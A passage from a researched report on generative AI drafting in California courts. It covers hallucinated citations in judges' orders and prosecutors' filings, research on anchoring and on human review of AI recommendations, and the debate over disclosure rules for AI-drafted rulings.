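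The second was an emergency order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, dated 20 July, in a suit brought by a teachers' union. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations from four people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The defendants asked the court to clarify the order, and the judge replaced it within three days. Wingate (2025) told the Senate that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case's docket. He maintained that the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

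Both judges said that staff had put an early draft on the public record by mistake, before the usual review. If so, these cases are weak evidence of how well a careful review works, but they do show that a busy office can skip one. Bruce Green, a legal ethics scholar at Fordham, doubted that this was the full explanation. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that the two stray drafts both involved misuse of AI. Green's suspicion is reasonable. If judges' offices often release unchecked drafts, most of those drafts would contain no obvious errors and nobody would notice.

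Neals has since put the ban on generative AI into a written policy and tightened the office's review. Wingate now has a second law clerk check every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The printouts should stop invented cases and make the real ones easy for the judge to read. Catching the four irrelevant declarations would still have required looking at the case file.

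A Georgia case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, is more troubling because the trial judge signed an order that relied on fake cases, and an appeals court had to undo it. Willison (2025) quotes the legal blogger Joe Patrice, who wrote after the ruling that it had only been a matter of time before a "busy or apathetic judge" approved one side's proposed order without checking the citations. Judges have long signed orders that lawyers drafted for them, so an AI clerk would add to an existing risk.

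### How often courts find invented material

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to the ABA Journal article *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

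The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, so it grew by 150 in six weeks. That is more than the 117 cases logged for the whole quarter, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. The totals for recent quarters will probably rise too.

The database also can't show how common these errors are. According to Charlotin in *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An invented case is included only if somebody notices it and a judge writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

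For the same reason, the database is a poor guide to what happens inside courts. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October, and all but about 20 named a lawyer or a person without one. The exceptions include judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. Courts may make very few of these mistakes, but the database would not normally include an invented case in an internal memo, even if the judge relied on it, because the memo isn't a filing by a party.

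### The Nevada County prosecutors

In the autumn of 2025, prosecutors in California's Nevada County filed documents containing falsehoods in four felony cases after using generative AI to write or proofread them, CalMatters reported. The district attorney, Jesse Wilson, at first acknowledged only one bad brief, according to Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*.

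One of the documents opposed a habeas petition from a man denied bail. According to the appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy, the defence said the document cited fabricated authorities, mischaracterised the few real ones and misrepresented the record. The defence lawyer asked for $23,000 in fees for the time spent uncovering the errors, ABA Journal reported. The appeals court ordered a new bail hearing but twice refused to impose sanctions.

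In January 2026, the California Supreme Court sent the question of sanctions back to the appeals court. In August, the appeals court appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney. A few days earlier, Madison Maxwell, who had handled three of the four cases in her first job after law school, filed a sworn declaration. She said she hadn't known AI could cite cases that don't exist, and that a supervisor had refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. She still couldn't say for certain which errors came from AI, her own drafting or the effects of an illness.

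Maxwell's uncertainty matters for any court that plans to learn from its mistakes. Once a person has edited an AI draft, it can be hard to tell whether the person or the AI introduced an error, unless someone has kept the original. Maxwell's first explanation to a supervisor did not mention AI. She said that the cases were all real and that she had confused them because she had several open in different tabs, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*.

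Wilson's office said it had audited 18 months of cases and found no pattern of such errors beyond the four. Critics want an independent investigation, partly because few people are able to find these mistakes. The defence's petition pointed out that the county's public defender has less than half the district attorney's budget, and that neither defenders nor trial judges have the resources to check every case a prosecutor cites.

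### Mistakes that the parties would never see

The defence in Nevada County had the prosecutor's filing. It is a lawyer's job to look for weaknesses in the other side's filings, and an invented case is among the most useful to find. Learned Hand's memo would go only to the judge and court staff, so neither side could check it.

The parties can still catch a mistake if it appears in an order they can read, as the lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi did. In Los Angeles, a published tentative ruling may let civil lawyers catch a mistake before the decision is final.

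But an error can change a judge's mind without appearing in the order. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, an article for the nonprofit Free Law Project, Hicks (2026) lists which checks catch which errors in a lawyer's brief. The first three rows of this table adapt that list to a draft order, and the last two add errors that matter in criminal cases.

| Error in the draft | How a reviewer could find it | Could the parties find it? |
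|---|---|---|
| An invented case | Look it up in a database | Yes, if the order cites it |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Read the case | Yes, if the order cites it |
| A case that a later court overturned | Use a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Yes, if the order cites it |
| An important fact left out | Read the original filings | Perhaps, if they know the record well |
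| The wrong legal test | Know the law, or look it up | Yes, if they have a lawyer |

Hicks also reports research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes wrote briefs that dropped good arguments from a client's earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Those briefs could still read like ordinary legal writing. A memo to a judge could likewise leave out a prisoner's best argument or describe it too weakly.

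A published order gives the least protection to a prisoner without a lawyer, who may be the only person with a reason to challenge a wrongful denial. In such a case, the judge's review may be the only one the draft gets.

### Anchoring

One of the anonymous Los Angeles judges worried that colleagues would get stuck on the software's first analysis. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a starting point they were given. It can happen even when the starting point deserves no weight.

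The best-known experiment on American judges appears in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich. They asked 167 federal magistrate judges how much money to award a badly injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because the damages were supposedly below $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. The request clearly had no merit, given how severe the injuries were. The judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, which was 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others. Considering the $75,000 figure seems to have lowered their awards.

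A German study found something similar with prison sentences. In 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues gave experienced judges and prosecutors the file of an invented rape case and had them imagine a phone call from a journalist, who asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a certain figure. The average sentence was about 33 months when the journalist said three years and about 25 months when the journalist said one year.

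These results make it plausible that an AI draft would influence a judge, but they don't show by how much. The experiments used numbers, whereas a judge screening a petition chooses between denying it and letting it go forward. A draft also gives reasons, which could make it either more persuasive or easier to reject. Tom Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks exactly like a lawyer's work. But he is arguing by analogy, and a research attorney's memo also looks like a lawyer's work.

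Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools to lawyers, notes some evidence that judges can compensate for a bias if they know about it and want to correct it. But a judge reading an AI draft might not know which way to correct. Unlike a suspiciously low number, which a judge can offset by aiming higher, a reasonable-looking denial gives the judge no reason to think it is wrong.

### What happens when people work from AI recommendations

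The Los Angeles court helped with one of the most useful experiments on this question, using a different AI tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers, mostly at Stanford, worked with the court's judges and research attorneys on software for debt cases that the defendant never answers. Before ruling for the company that bought the debt, the court is supposed to check that the company's papers prove the amount, the date of the last payment and who has owned the debt. The files average about 55 pages, and the research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

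The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company. About 4% had defects so serious that the company should have received nothing, such as a lawsuit filed too late. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects of this kind, and the court had rejected none of them on the grounds the audit covered.

No AI was involved in those decisions. They show what human review can look like when people have four minutes per case, which is a problem for anyone relying on it to catch software errors. They are also a good argument for giving reviewers some help.

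The researchers then trained 66 law students to do the same checks and randomly split them into two groups. One group worked alone, while the other saw the software's recommendation on each requirement, with highlighted quotes from the file. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the software's mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students working alone got right. The gains from good recommendations outweighed these losses.

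By a rough count from the published figures, the students flagged about 75 of 89 defects with AI and about 67 without it. Most of that improvement came from one simple check, whether the company had asked for more money than it originally claimed. Checking who owned the debt took more reasoning, and both groups caught only three of six defects there. These numbers are small, and some cases appear more than once, but they fit the idea that AI helps people most when they can quickly verify its answer.

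A prisoner's petition is harder to check. A reviewer can check a payment date in seconds by clicking on a quote, but has to know the law and read the whole prosecution argument to decide whether a remark appealed to racial bias. The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys. An overloaded judge might catch fewer of the software's mistakes than the students did.

The largest experiment with working judges took place in Pakistan, whose trial courts handle both civil and criminal cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first group got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second got the assistant but only general training on technology and law. The third got only the general training.

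Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the typical level of participation, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases per district each year. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing appeared to improve a little.

This is the best evidence so far that judges can use AI to work faster without obviously doing worse. But a fall in appeals is only weak evidence of accuracy, because mistakes that nobody noticed or could afford to challenge don't lead to appeals. The trained judges also tended to use JudgeGPT more for limited tasks, such as improving text and summarising, than for writing whole passages or answering open-ended legal questions. An AI clerk that starts by giving the judge a complete ruling would encourage judges to use AI for those larger tasks instead.

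### Judges who ignore the computer

Judges don't always do what software recommends. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges setting bail to consider a risk assessment, a score estimating how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit another crime. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The law changed how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

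Experienced judges have their own views and sometimes trust them over a machine's advice, so critics shouldn't assume that judges will follow an AI draft blindly. Judges can also err by overriding good advice, which occasionally harms defendants.

But a judge who ignores a bail score can make the decision in the usual way, while one who rejects a draft ruling has to write another, or ask for one, with more motions waiting. Because accepting a draft is easier, judges will probably override drafts less often than they override scores.

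A small pilot might give a misleading answer to this question. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's response to an algorithm as depending partly on the experiment's design, including which cases come with a score. The six Los Angeles judges know they are testing a new product and may well read its drafts more sceptically than a judge who has used it every day for three years.

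### Ways to make the review stronger

A judge can guard against anchoring most directly by reaching a view before reading the draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes decides a case first and then has AI draft the ruling in areas of law he knows especially well, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. "I'm doing my own preparation," he said.

Researchers have tested this order of work, though not in court. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of showing people AI advice about meals. People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, for instance by having them choose an answer before they saw the AI's. But they liked those designs least. Judges might also dislike deciding first, since they would have to read the filings and would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

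The software could instead write two drafts, one for each possible outcome. This would help most with prisoners' petitions, because the judge may have no brief from a lawyer for the prisoner. In the invented robbery case, the draft in the prisoner's favor would have had to quote the words "hood" and "predator", so the judge would almost certainly have seen them.

Some evidence from outside law supports this approach. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read. People answered correctly 88% of the time after seeing two AI models argue for different answers, compared with 60% without help. A judge can read the record and has to apply law to it, so the benefit in court could be much smaller.

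Whether a judge catches errors also depends on what the software shows. Worledge and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while pointing them to evidence they could check made them less likely to. They also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Learned Hand already links its statements to their sources, so judges who want to rely on it safely should probably spend more time reading those sources and less reading its summaries.

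A court could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Princeton researchers planted errors in old briefs to see whether software would find them, and a court could test its judges and research attorneys the same way. Airports do this with software that sometimes inserts an image of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A court should use motions that judges have already decided, so that no planted error can harm anyone.

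Suppose a court planted one serious error in each of 50 drafts and the reviewers found 40 of them. Their true catch rate would probably be between two thirds and nine tenths. If the tool made serious errors in 3% of its drafts and reviewers caught 80% of those, about six in every 1,000 rulings would still contain a serious error.

The planted errors should include more than fake citations. Some drafts should put the burden of proof on the wrong side in a warrantless search, or leave out the one line of testimony that helps the defendant. The court should repeat the exercise every few months, particularly if the software improves, because people who have read 200 good drafts in a row tend to read the next one less carefully.

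## Why are litigants not told, and what would telling them change?

A defence lawyer could look for errors that a judge's review had missed, but only if the lawyer knew that software had drafted something. California almost never requires its courts to disclose this. Courts can promise to disclose more, but Los Angeles and Riverside seem to have promised only what the state requires.

### The two provisions

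The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains two provisions on generative AI, both in force since 1 September 2025. Rule 10.430 binds courts, while Standard 10.80 gives judges non-binding advice.

Under rule 10.430, any court that does not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The policy must cover all use of AI by court staff, but it must cover judges' use only outside their "adjudicative role", which roughly means when they are not deciding cases. It must keep nonpublic information out of AI systems that outsiders can access, forbid unlawful discrimination, and require people to take reasonable steps to verify AI material and remove bias from it. It must also require disclosure, but only if the final version of a work given to the public "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The court must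 then add a label that names the AI system and describes how the court used it.

Standard 10.80 covers judges who use AI to decide cases. It deals with the same risks but uses "should" instead of "must". A judge who uses AI to create content for the public "should consider whether to disclose" it, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the standard.

As a result, a judge who has AI write an entire notice about courthouse parking must label it, but one who uses AI for an entire order denying a motion only has to consider labeling it. Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, objected before the Judicial Council adopted the provisions, saying that deciding cases arguably demands the most transparency. The Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which drafted both provisions, replied in a final report that appears with the Judicial Council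 of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). It did not think a court rule should impose duties on judges deciding cases, and preferred to leave that to the state's code of judicial ethics. It also declined to define "adjudicative role", partly because it considered judges best placed to decide which of their tasks counted.

Mihalovich and Johnson report that the Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only if generative AI wrote an entire motion, decision or other document. If that paraphrase is exact, both policies go beyond the rule's requirements by covering judges' decisions, but they keep its very high threshold for disclosure.

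The wording is probably close to that of the Santa Barbara Superior Court's policy (2025), which the court adopted on the last permitted day. That policy requires a disclaimer, watermark or statement on a work for the public if its final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". Many policies are likely to read this way, because a court can comply with the rule by copying the required parts of a state model policy.

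The 51 replies to CalMatters' records requests showed that a majority of the state's superior courts had policies. CalMatters doesn't report how many of these policies go beyond the state minimum on disclosure. Delfino had suggested encouraging courts to post their policies online, but the task force set this aside as outside the scope of its proposal. A defendant who wants to know what a court has promised may therefore have to file a records request.

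### One memo, from upload to ruling

Suppose a court extended its use of Learned Hand to motions to suppress, and the driver in the earlier invented case asked the court to exclude the bag of white powder.

If a research attorney uploads a motion, the prosecutor's opposition and the police report, and the software writes a memo recommending that the judge deny the motion, the court's policy requires the attorney, as a member of the court's staff, to take reasonable steps to check the memo. But nobody has to disclose that the software wrote it, because a memo to a judge is not a work provided to the public.

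If an attorney fixes two citations in an AI-drafted memo, rewrites a paragraph and sends the memo to the judge, rule 10.430 doesn't require the attorney to mention the software. The standard advises judges to verify AI material that other people prepare for them, but a judge who doesn't know that the memo came from AI can't follow that advice.

A judge who reads the memo, agrees with it and writes a tentative ruling is deciding a case, so only the standard applies. The standard's suggestion about disclosure concerns AI used to create content for the public. A judge who personally wrote every word of the ruling could reasonably conclude that the suggestion doesn't cover it, even though the ruling's facts, cases and result all came from the memo.

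If the software also drafts the tentative ruling and the judge edits it, the driver's lawyer receives text that AI wrote, but the text is no longer "entirely" AI output. The task force described the rule as covering content that "has not been created or edited by a person", so changing a few sentences would probably be enough to exempt the ruling.

The disclosure rule is especially awkward in Los Angeles, where the court requires judges to edit the AI's draft. Editing it removes the only thing that would have triggered disclosure.

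If a judge broke the court's rule and issued the draft unchanged, a policy that went no further than rule 10.430 might still not require a label, because that rule excludes judges' work on cases. The staff policy might apply if a research attorney had produced the draft, but the task force admitted that this would be hard to work out when a staff attorney had written part of a ruling. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies may require a label in such cases if they do cover decisions.

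Riverside's attorneys mainly use the tool for research memos, so the disclosure duty doesn't cover that use. It applies to uses such as a chatbot that answers the public's questions on a court's website, one of the task force's examples.

### How "a substantial portion" became "entirely"

California's chief justice created the task force in May 2024. The task force's first draft of the rule, published for comment in the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025), was considerably stricter and would have required disclosure whenever AI output made up "a substantial portion" of the final version of a written or visual work for the public.

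That version would not have covered the memo in the driver's case, because it stays inside the court. But if a research attorney had used AI to generate most of the tentative ruling, the court's policy would arguably have required a label, however much the judge edited the rest. The change therefore matters most for draft rulings, which Los Angeles has been testing.

The task force received 19 comments between 13 March and 17 April 2025. Two commenters supported the proposal outright, six supported it with changes, five opposed it and six took no position. Twelve suggested changes to the disclosure provisions but disagreed on the direction.

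Several groups wanted more disclosure. The Orange County Bar Association asked courts to disclose any material influence AI had on a text or decision, and to certify that a person had checked the AI's work. The California Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers, wanted courts to disclose whenever they used AI to draft something.

Others thought the duty was already too broad. One superior court warned that mandatory disclosure could burden courts "without meaningfully enhancing public trust or accountability", and would probably discourage appropriate uses of AI. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor whose team was working with the Los Angeles court on other AI tools, proposed giving court staff the same discretion as judges.

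Many commenters wanted to know what "substantial" meant. Curtis Karnow, a judge in San Francisco, said people usually take an AI draft, check the sources and lightly edit perhaps every sentence. He asked whether the result still contained a substantial portion of AI output. He also pointed out that AI might supply only a few lines, but that those could be the most important part of a document.

Delfino's proposed definition would have required disclosure if AI output made up more than 20% of a public document, or if it materially influenced the reasoning, language or outcome. She also wanted disclosure when AI "materially informs the reasoning, analysis, or resolution of a case", even if none of its text reaches the public.

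Her comment described a scenario much like the driver's case, in which a research attorney uses AI to generate much of a draft and the judge adopts it without knowing that AI was used. Delfino warned that disclosure would then depend on who had used the AI and whether they thought the duty applied to them. The task force replied that it would consider revising the model policy to address research attorneys "as time and resources permit".

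Six commenters wanted to go further and bar AI from adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. Lamar Baker, a Court of Appeal justice in Los Angeles, thought judges should not use AI to decide cases for now, except perhaps through the research functions of Lexis and Westlaw. As Baker read the standard, an appeal judge could upload the briefs and record to a private AI system, have it write the opinion, and file that opinion as the court's, as long as the judge read it first. The judge would not have to tell the parties or even the other judges on the case.

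If the task force insisted on letting judges use AI, Baker wanted something like a small pilot program, with "much greater public transparency" about what the participating courts were doing. Los Angeles began a small pilot less than a year later. To its credit, it announced the pilot publicly, but it has refused to say whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tested on their cases.

### The task force's reasons

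The task force defended the narrower rule on several grounds, some of them better than others.

It considered keeping and defining the term "substantial portion", but concluded that this would be premature because courts were only beginning to find good uses for AI. That conclusion was fair in June 2025, when most courts had no tool that drafted whole rulings and a number such as 20% would have been a guess. The argument is weaker now that the state's largest trial court has spent most of a year testing such a tool.

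The task force also worried that a broad duty to disclose AI use would require disclosures that give the public no important information. Its example was a staff attorney who uses an AI research tool from a trusted legal publisher, which may be no riskier than the publisher's older search engine. Email programs and word processors now include AI features too. If courts had to disclose all of this, nearly every ruling would carry the same label and people would stop reading it. Something similar happened in California with Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that put warnings about cancer-causing chemicals in so many shops, hotels and car parks that few people notice them.

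This is a good objection to disclosing every use of AI but a poor one to disclosing that software drafted a ruling, because a rule could cover drafts and exclude search engines and spell checkers.

The task force also reasoned that narrowing mandatory disclosure would reduce conflicts between the rule and the standard. That is true, but it would do so by removing part of the duty to disclose.

The task force was more persuasive in arguing against a ban. One commenter wanted to forbid any AI use that might affect the substance of a decision, and the task force pointed out that this would rule out trusted legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. It thought the ethics code probably already prevents judges from having AI decide issues or write opinions for them, and that the state's judicial ethics committees should settle the details. But a judge can comply with every ethical duty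 without telling a defendant that software wrote the first draft.

Any court may adopt a stricter policy, including a broader duty to disclose, according to the Judicial Council of California's report. Los Angeles and Riverside can therefore change their practice on their own. The task force also planned to keep gathering information about how courts use AI, then decide whether the state needed a different disclosure requirement.

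By early December 2026, no amendment to either provision had surfaced. The rule does not require courts to report what they use AI for, and courts that never have to disclose anything will draw very few complaints about disclosure, so the task force may have trouble learning whether its narrow version works.

### What California asks of everyone else

Courts have been stricter with the people who appear before them than with judges. In August 2026, the appellate division of the Orange County Superior Court (2026) ordered that it would attribute any AI errors in a filing to the person who signed it and to any other lawyer or self-represented party named on it. Someone who fails to verify citations may face sanctions, while standard 10.80 sets no penalty for judges who ignore it, though other rules of judicial conduct still apply.

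The Santa Clara County Superior Court requires anyone who files ex parte material to disclose text, recordings or images that AI produced. Ex parte material is papers in a request that a court may decide without the usual chance for the other side to respond. The rule makes sense because an opponent has less opportunity to catch a mistake. Neither side can catch a mistake in a memo that goes only to the judge, so the same reasoning would support telling the parties about an AI memo.

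State legislators have also considered stricter rules for private arbitrators. In January 2026, the state Senate passed SB 574, a bill on AI in legal work. That version would require arbitrators to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

There is a reasonable argument for treating judges differently from lawyers. Lawyers are trying to win, so a court has reason to be suspicious of what they file, while a judge has no client and takes responsibility for the result. Judges have also never had to disclose which parts of a ruling a clerk wrote, and Delfino accepted that internal memos have traditionally stayed private. But people know roughly what a young lawyer working as a clerk can and can't do, and they have no similar sense of what Learned Hand can do.

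### Would disclosure cause unjustified mistrust?

The task force feared that broad disclosure "might cause unjustified mistrust", because people might take an AI label to mean that a document was unreliable or that no human had worked on it. This concern assumes that people would trust a ruling less if they knew about the AI, and that they would be wrong to.

In the public comments, Engstrom made the fullest argument against disclosure. He was writing about self-help materials, such as a leaflet explaining how to respond to an eviction notice, and worried that readers would reject accurate information because of a reflexive dislike of machine-written text. A tenant who ignores a good leaflet might miss a deadline. But a ruling binds people whether or not they trust it, so the danger there is instead that the losing side will regard the process as unfair.

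Research supports the claim that disclosure reduces trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, investment funds and others who had used AI at work. People consistently trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not mention it. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed it.

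The last finding is a problem for a court that hopes to avoid mistrust by staying quiet, because silence protects trust only while nobody finds out. Anonymous judges, a newspaper and a nonprofit newsroom have already discussed the Los Angeles court's tool in public, and CalMatters' headline, as KQED republished it, included the words "You Won't Know if It's Looking at Your Case".

Experiments on courts have found a similar preference for people over machines. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of invented legal proceedings. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand how it had reached its decision.

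Participants seemed to doubt that AI judges would be accurate and thorough more than they doubted that AI judges would treat people with dignity. If so, a court could reduce some of the mistrust by publishing good test results and explaining what the judge personally read, information that a label saying AI was used would not provide.

These experiments have serious limits as evidence about California defendants. The participants read about strangers and had nothing at stake if the decision was wrong. A man who has just lost a motion to suppress and now expects to go to prison may distrust the ruling regardless of who wrote it. A prisoner who believes that a judge's racial bias affected his sentence might even prefer software.

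The 2022 study also compared human judges with AI judges, whereas Learned Hand drafts for a human judge who signs the ruling. People might find that arrangement nearly as fair as an ordinary ruling because a person still decides, or they might suspect that the judge approved a draft without reading the file. Their reaction would probably depend on the wording of the notice, so a court could test several versions on members of the public before choosing one.

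The claim that this mistrust would be unjustified is much harder to support. It would be unjustified if Learned Hand were at least as reliable as the work it replaces, but nobody seems to have published results that show this. A defendant who trusts a ruling a little less after hearing that it was drafted by software whose reliability hasn't been measured is being fairly sensible. That reaction would be less reasonable if a careful study had found that the software made half as many serious errors as research attorneys did.

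Some mistrust would also be useful, because a defence lawyer who knows that AI drafted a ruling is more likely to read the cases it cites, which is the surest way to catch a misused one. The task force treated mistrust purely as a drawback.

The superior court that feared disclosure would discourage good uses of AI may still have been right. Judges might avoid a helpful tool if they expected every losing party to complain about it. Some complaints would be frivolous, and a lawyer could file a motion objecting to an AI draft merely to delay a case. A court could limit this by stating that a notice is informational and does not by itself give anyone grounds to reopen a ruling. That statement would not settle whether the law ever gives a defendant such grounds.

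### Courts elsewhere

California is not unusual in leaving disclosure to judges. Guidance for judges in England and Wales notes that they generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Some other legal systems have asked for more disclosure.

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, used ChatGPT while deciding whether an autistic child's family should be excused from medical fees, and voluntarily included the questions and answers in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in decision T-323 of 2024 and concluded that the software had not replaced the judge's own reasoning. The court also set out principles for other judges, including a duty to disclose that they have used AI, how far they relied on it, and where its output appears in the case.

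The Colombian judges could examine whether ChatGPT had replaced the Cartagena judge's reasoning because they could read the exchange. If the Cartagena judge had worked under California's provisions and not disclosed using ChatGPT, they would probably have had nothing to review.

Under Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it. But the court's internal system must automatically log the use, so that officials can compile statistics, monitor the technology and carry out audits. A Brazilian defendant may know no more than a Californian one, but officials can later find out how many rulings involved AI and whether those rulings were wrong more often.

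In December 2023, Canada's Federal Court announced that it would not use AI, and in particular automated decision-making tools, in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. This commitment would not tell litigants whether AI had played a part in their case, but it gives lawyers and the public a chance to object before the court adopts a tool. Some Los Angeles judges, by contrast, first heard about their own court's contract after the pilot had started.

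The European Union has the most direct rule on paper. Its AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply law to facts. An organisation that uses such a system to help make decisions about people must tell those people. The Act makes an exception for some systems that only do preparatory work, and a court could try to argue that a research memo qualifies. The duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the rules for this group of systems until December 2027.

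None of these approaches has been proven to work. Colombia's principle depends on judges being honest about what they used, and Brazil's log helps only if someone studies it. But they show that California had options between labelling everything and labelling almost nothing.

### Ways of telling people

A court that wanted to tell litigants more could do so in several ways, some of which would fit together.

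| What the court does | What a defendant learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a general notice | The court uses the tool on certain kinds of motion | It doesn't show whether the tool worked on this case |
| Gives notice in each case | Software drafted a memo or ruling here | It offers nothing to check |
| Describes the tool's part in each case | Whether the software searched, summarised, drafted or recommended a result | It depends on accurate records |
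| Keeps the draft for auditors or a later court | Nothing directly | Somebody has to ask for it |
| Releases the draft | The facts, law and result the software proposed | It exposes part of the judge's preparation |

A general notice would take little effort, and there seems to be no good argument against it. The court could post its AI policy, its contract, the results of its quarterly reviews, and a list of the motions on which judges and staff may use the tool. People could then question the court's choices before anyone's liberty depended on them. Los Angeles has already announced its pilot, so it would only need to keep the public up to date. But the driver would have learned almost nothing from a general notice. If a court uses the software on a third of its suppression motions, defendants still don't know whether it was used on theirs.

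Notifying litigants in each case would take very little extra work. The court could have the software add a line to the case record whenever it produced a draft. The judge would also see that line and wouldn't have to rely on a research attorney to mention the draft.

It is harder to decide which uses should trigger a notice. The percentage of text the software wrote would be a poor test, because a few words can decide a case. In the invented robbery petition, the phrase "harsh language" hid the two words that mattered most, yet it would have been a tiny fraction of any order. A simpler test would be whether the software drafted any part of the ruling, or any memo that recommended a result. A research attorney could answer yes or no regardless of later changes to the text, which would also address Karnow's question about drafts that somebody has edited line by line.

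The timing of a notice also matters, particularly for prisoners. A court can reject a petition on the papers alone, so a notice printed on the order would arrive with the denial. A prisoner without a lawyer could do little with it except mention it in a new petition to the Court of Appeal. For Racial Justice Act petitions, the court could notify the State Public Defender whenever a draft would deny the petitioner a lawyer, so that the notice reached someone able to act on it.

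Early notice might also improve the judge's work. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. People tend to think more carefully if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already decided. Judges already expect lawyers to scrutinise their rulings, so the effect might be small. But a judge who knew from the start that the parties would be told about an AI draft would have another reason to read the file.

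The notice would be more useful if it described what the tool did. "The court used AI" is too vague to help, but the driver's lawyer would know what to worry about if the notice said "software drafted this ruling from the motion, the opposition and the police report, before the hearing." The lawyer could point out that the officer's testimony had since changed and ask the judge to make new findings. Rule 10.430 already requires this kind of detail for documents written entirely by AI, so courts would not need to invent a new form of label.

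The parties would learn the most from seeing the draft. Anyone who compared the invented robbery petition with the draft denial would see that the software had left out "hood" and "predator". The driver's lawyer could see that the finding about the flashlight came from the police report.

Many judges would strongly resist this. Their preparation has always been private, partly so that they can explore an argument and change their minds without the losing side using it against them. Delfino thought disclosing every internal use would intrude on judges' deliberations. Lawyers would exploit any difference between a draft and the final ruling, and judges might then stick more closely to the draft, which no one should want.

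The case for keeping memos private is weaker when software writes them than when people do. A research attorney might hesitate to criticise a judge's favourite theory if the memo were going to become public, but software has no career to protect. The judge's side of the exchange does deserve protection, such as follow-up questions that reveal doubts about a witness. A court could release the software's first draft and keep those questions private. California's civil judges already publish tentative rulings and let lawyers challenge them, so showing people a provisional answer is a familiar practice.

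In criminal cases, a sensible starting point would be to notify litigants in each case before the decision and briefly describe what the software did. The court should also keep the first draft unaltered, so that nobody has to guess which errors came from the software, as the Nevada County prosecutor did. The court could release that draft if a serious dispute arose, without publishing the drafts from every case.

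## Does a defendant have a right to know?

California's court rules give defendants almost no right to learn that software drafted a ruling. The United States Constitution might give them one, but as of early December 2026 no American court appeared to have decided the question. A defendant would have a good argument if the software had given the judge facts that the defence never saw. The argument would be much weaker if the software, like a research attorney, had only analysed papers that both sides already had.

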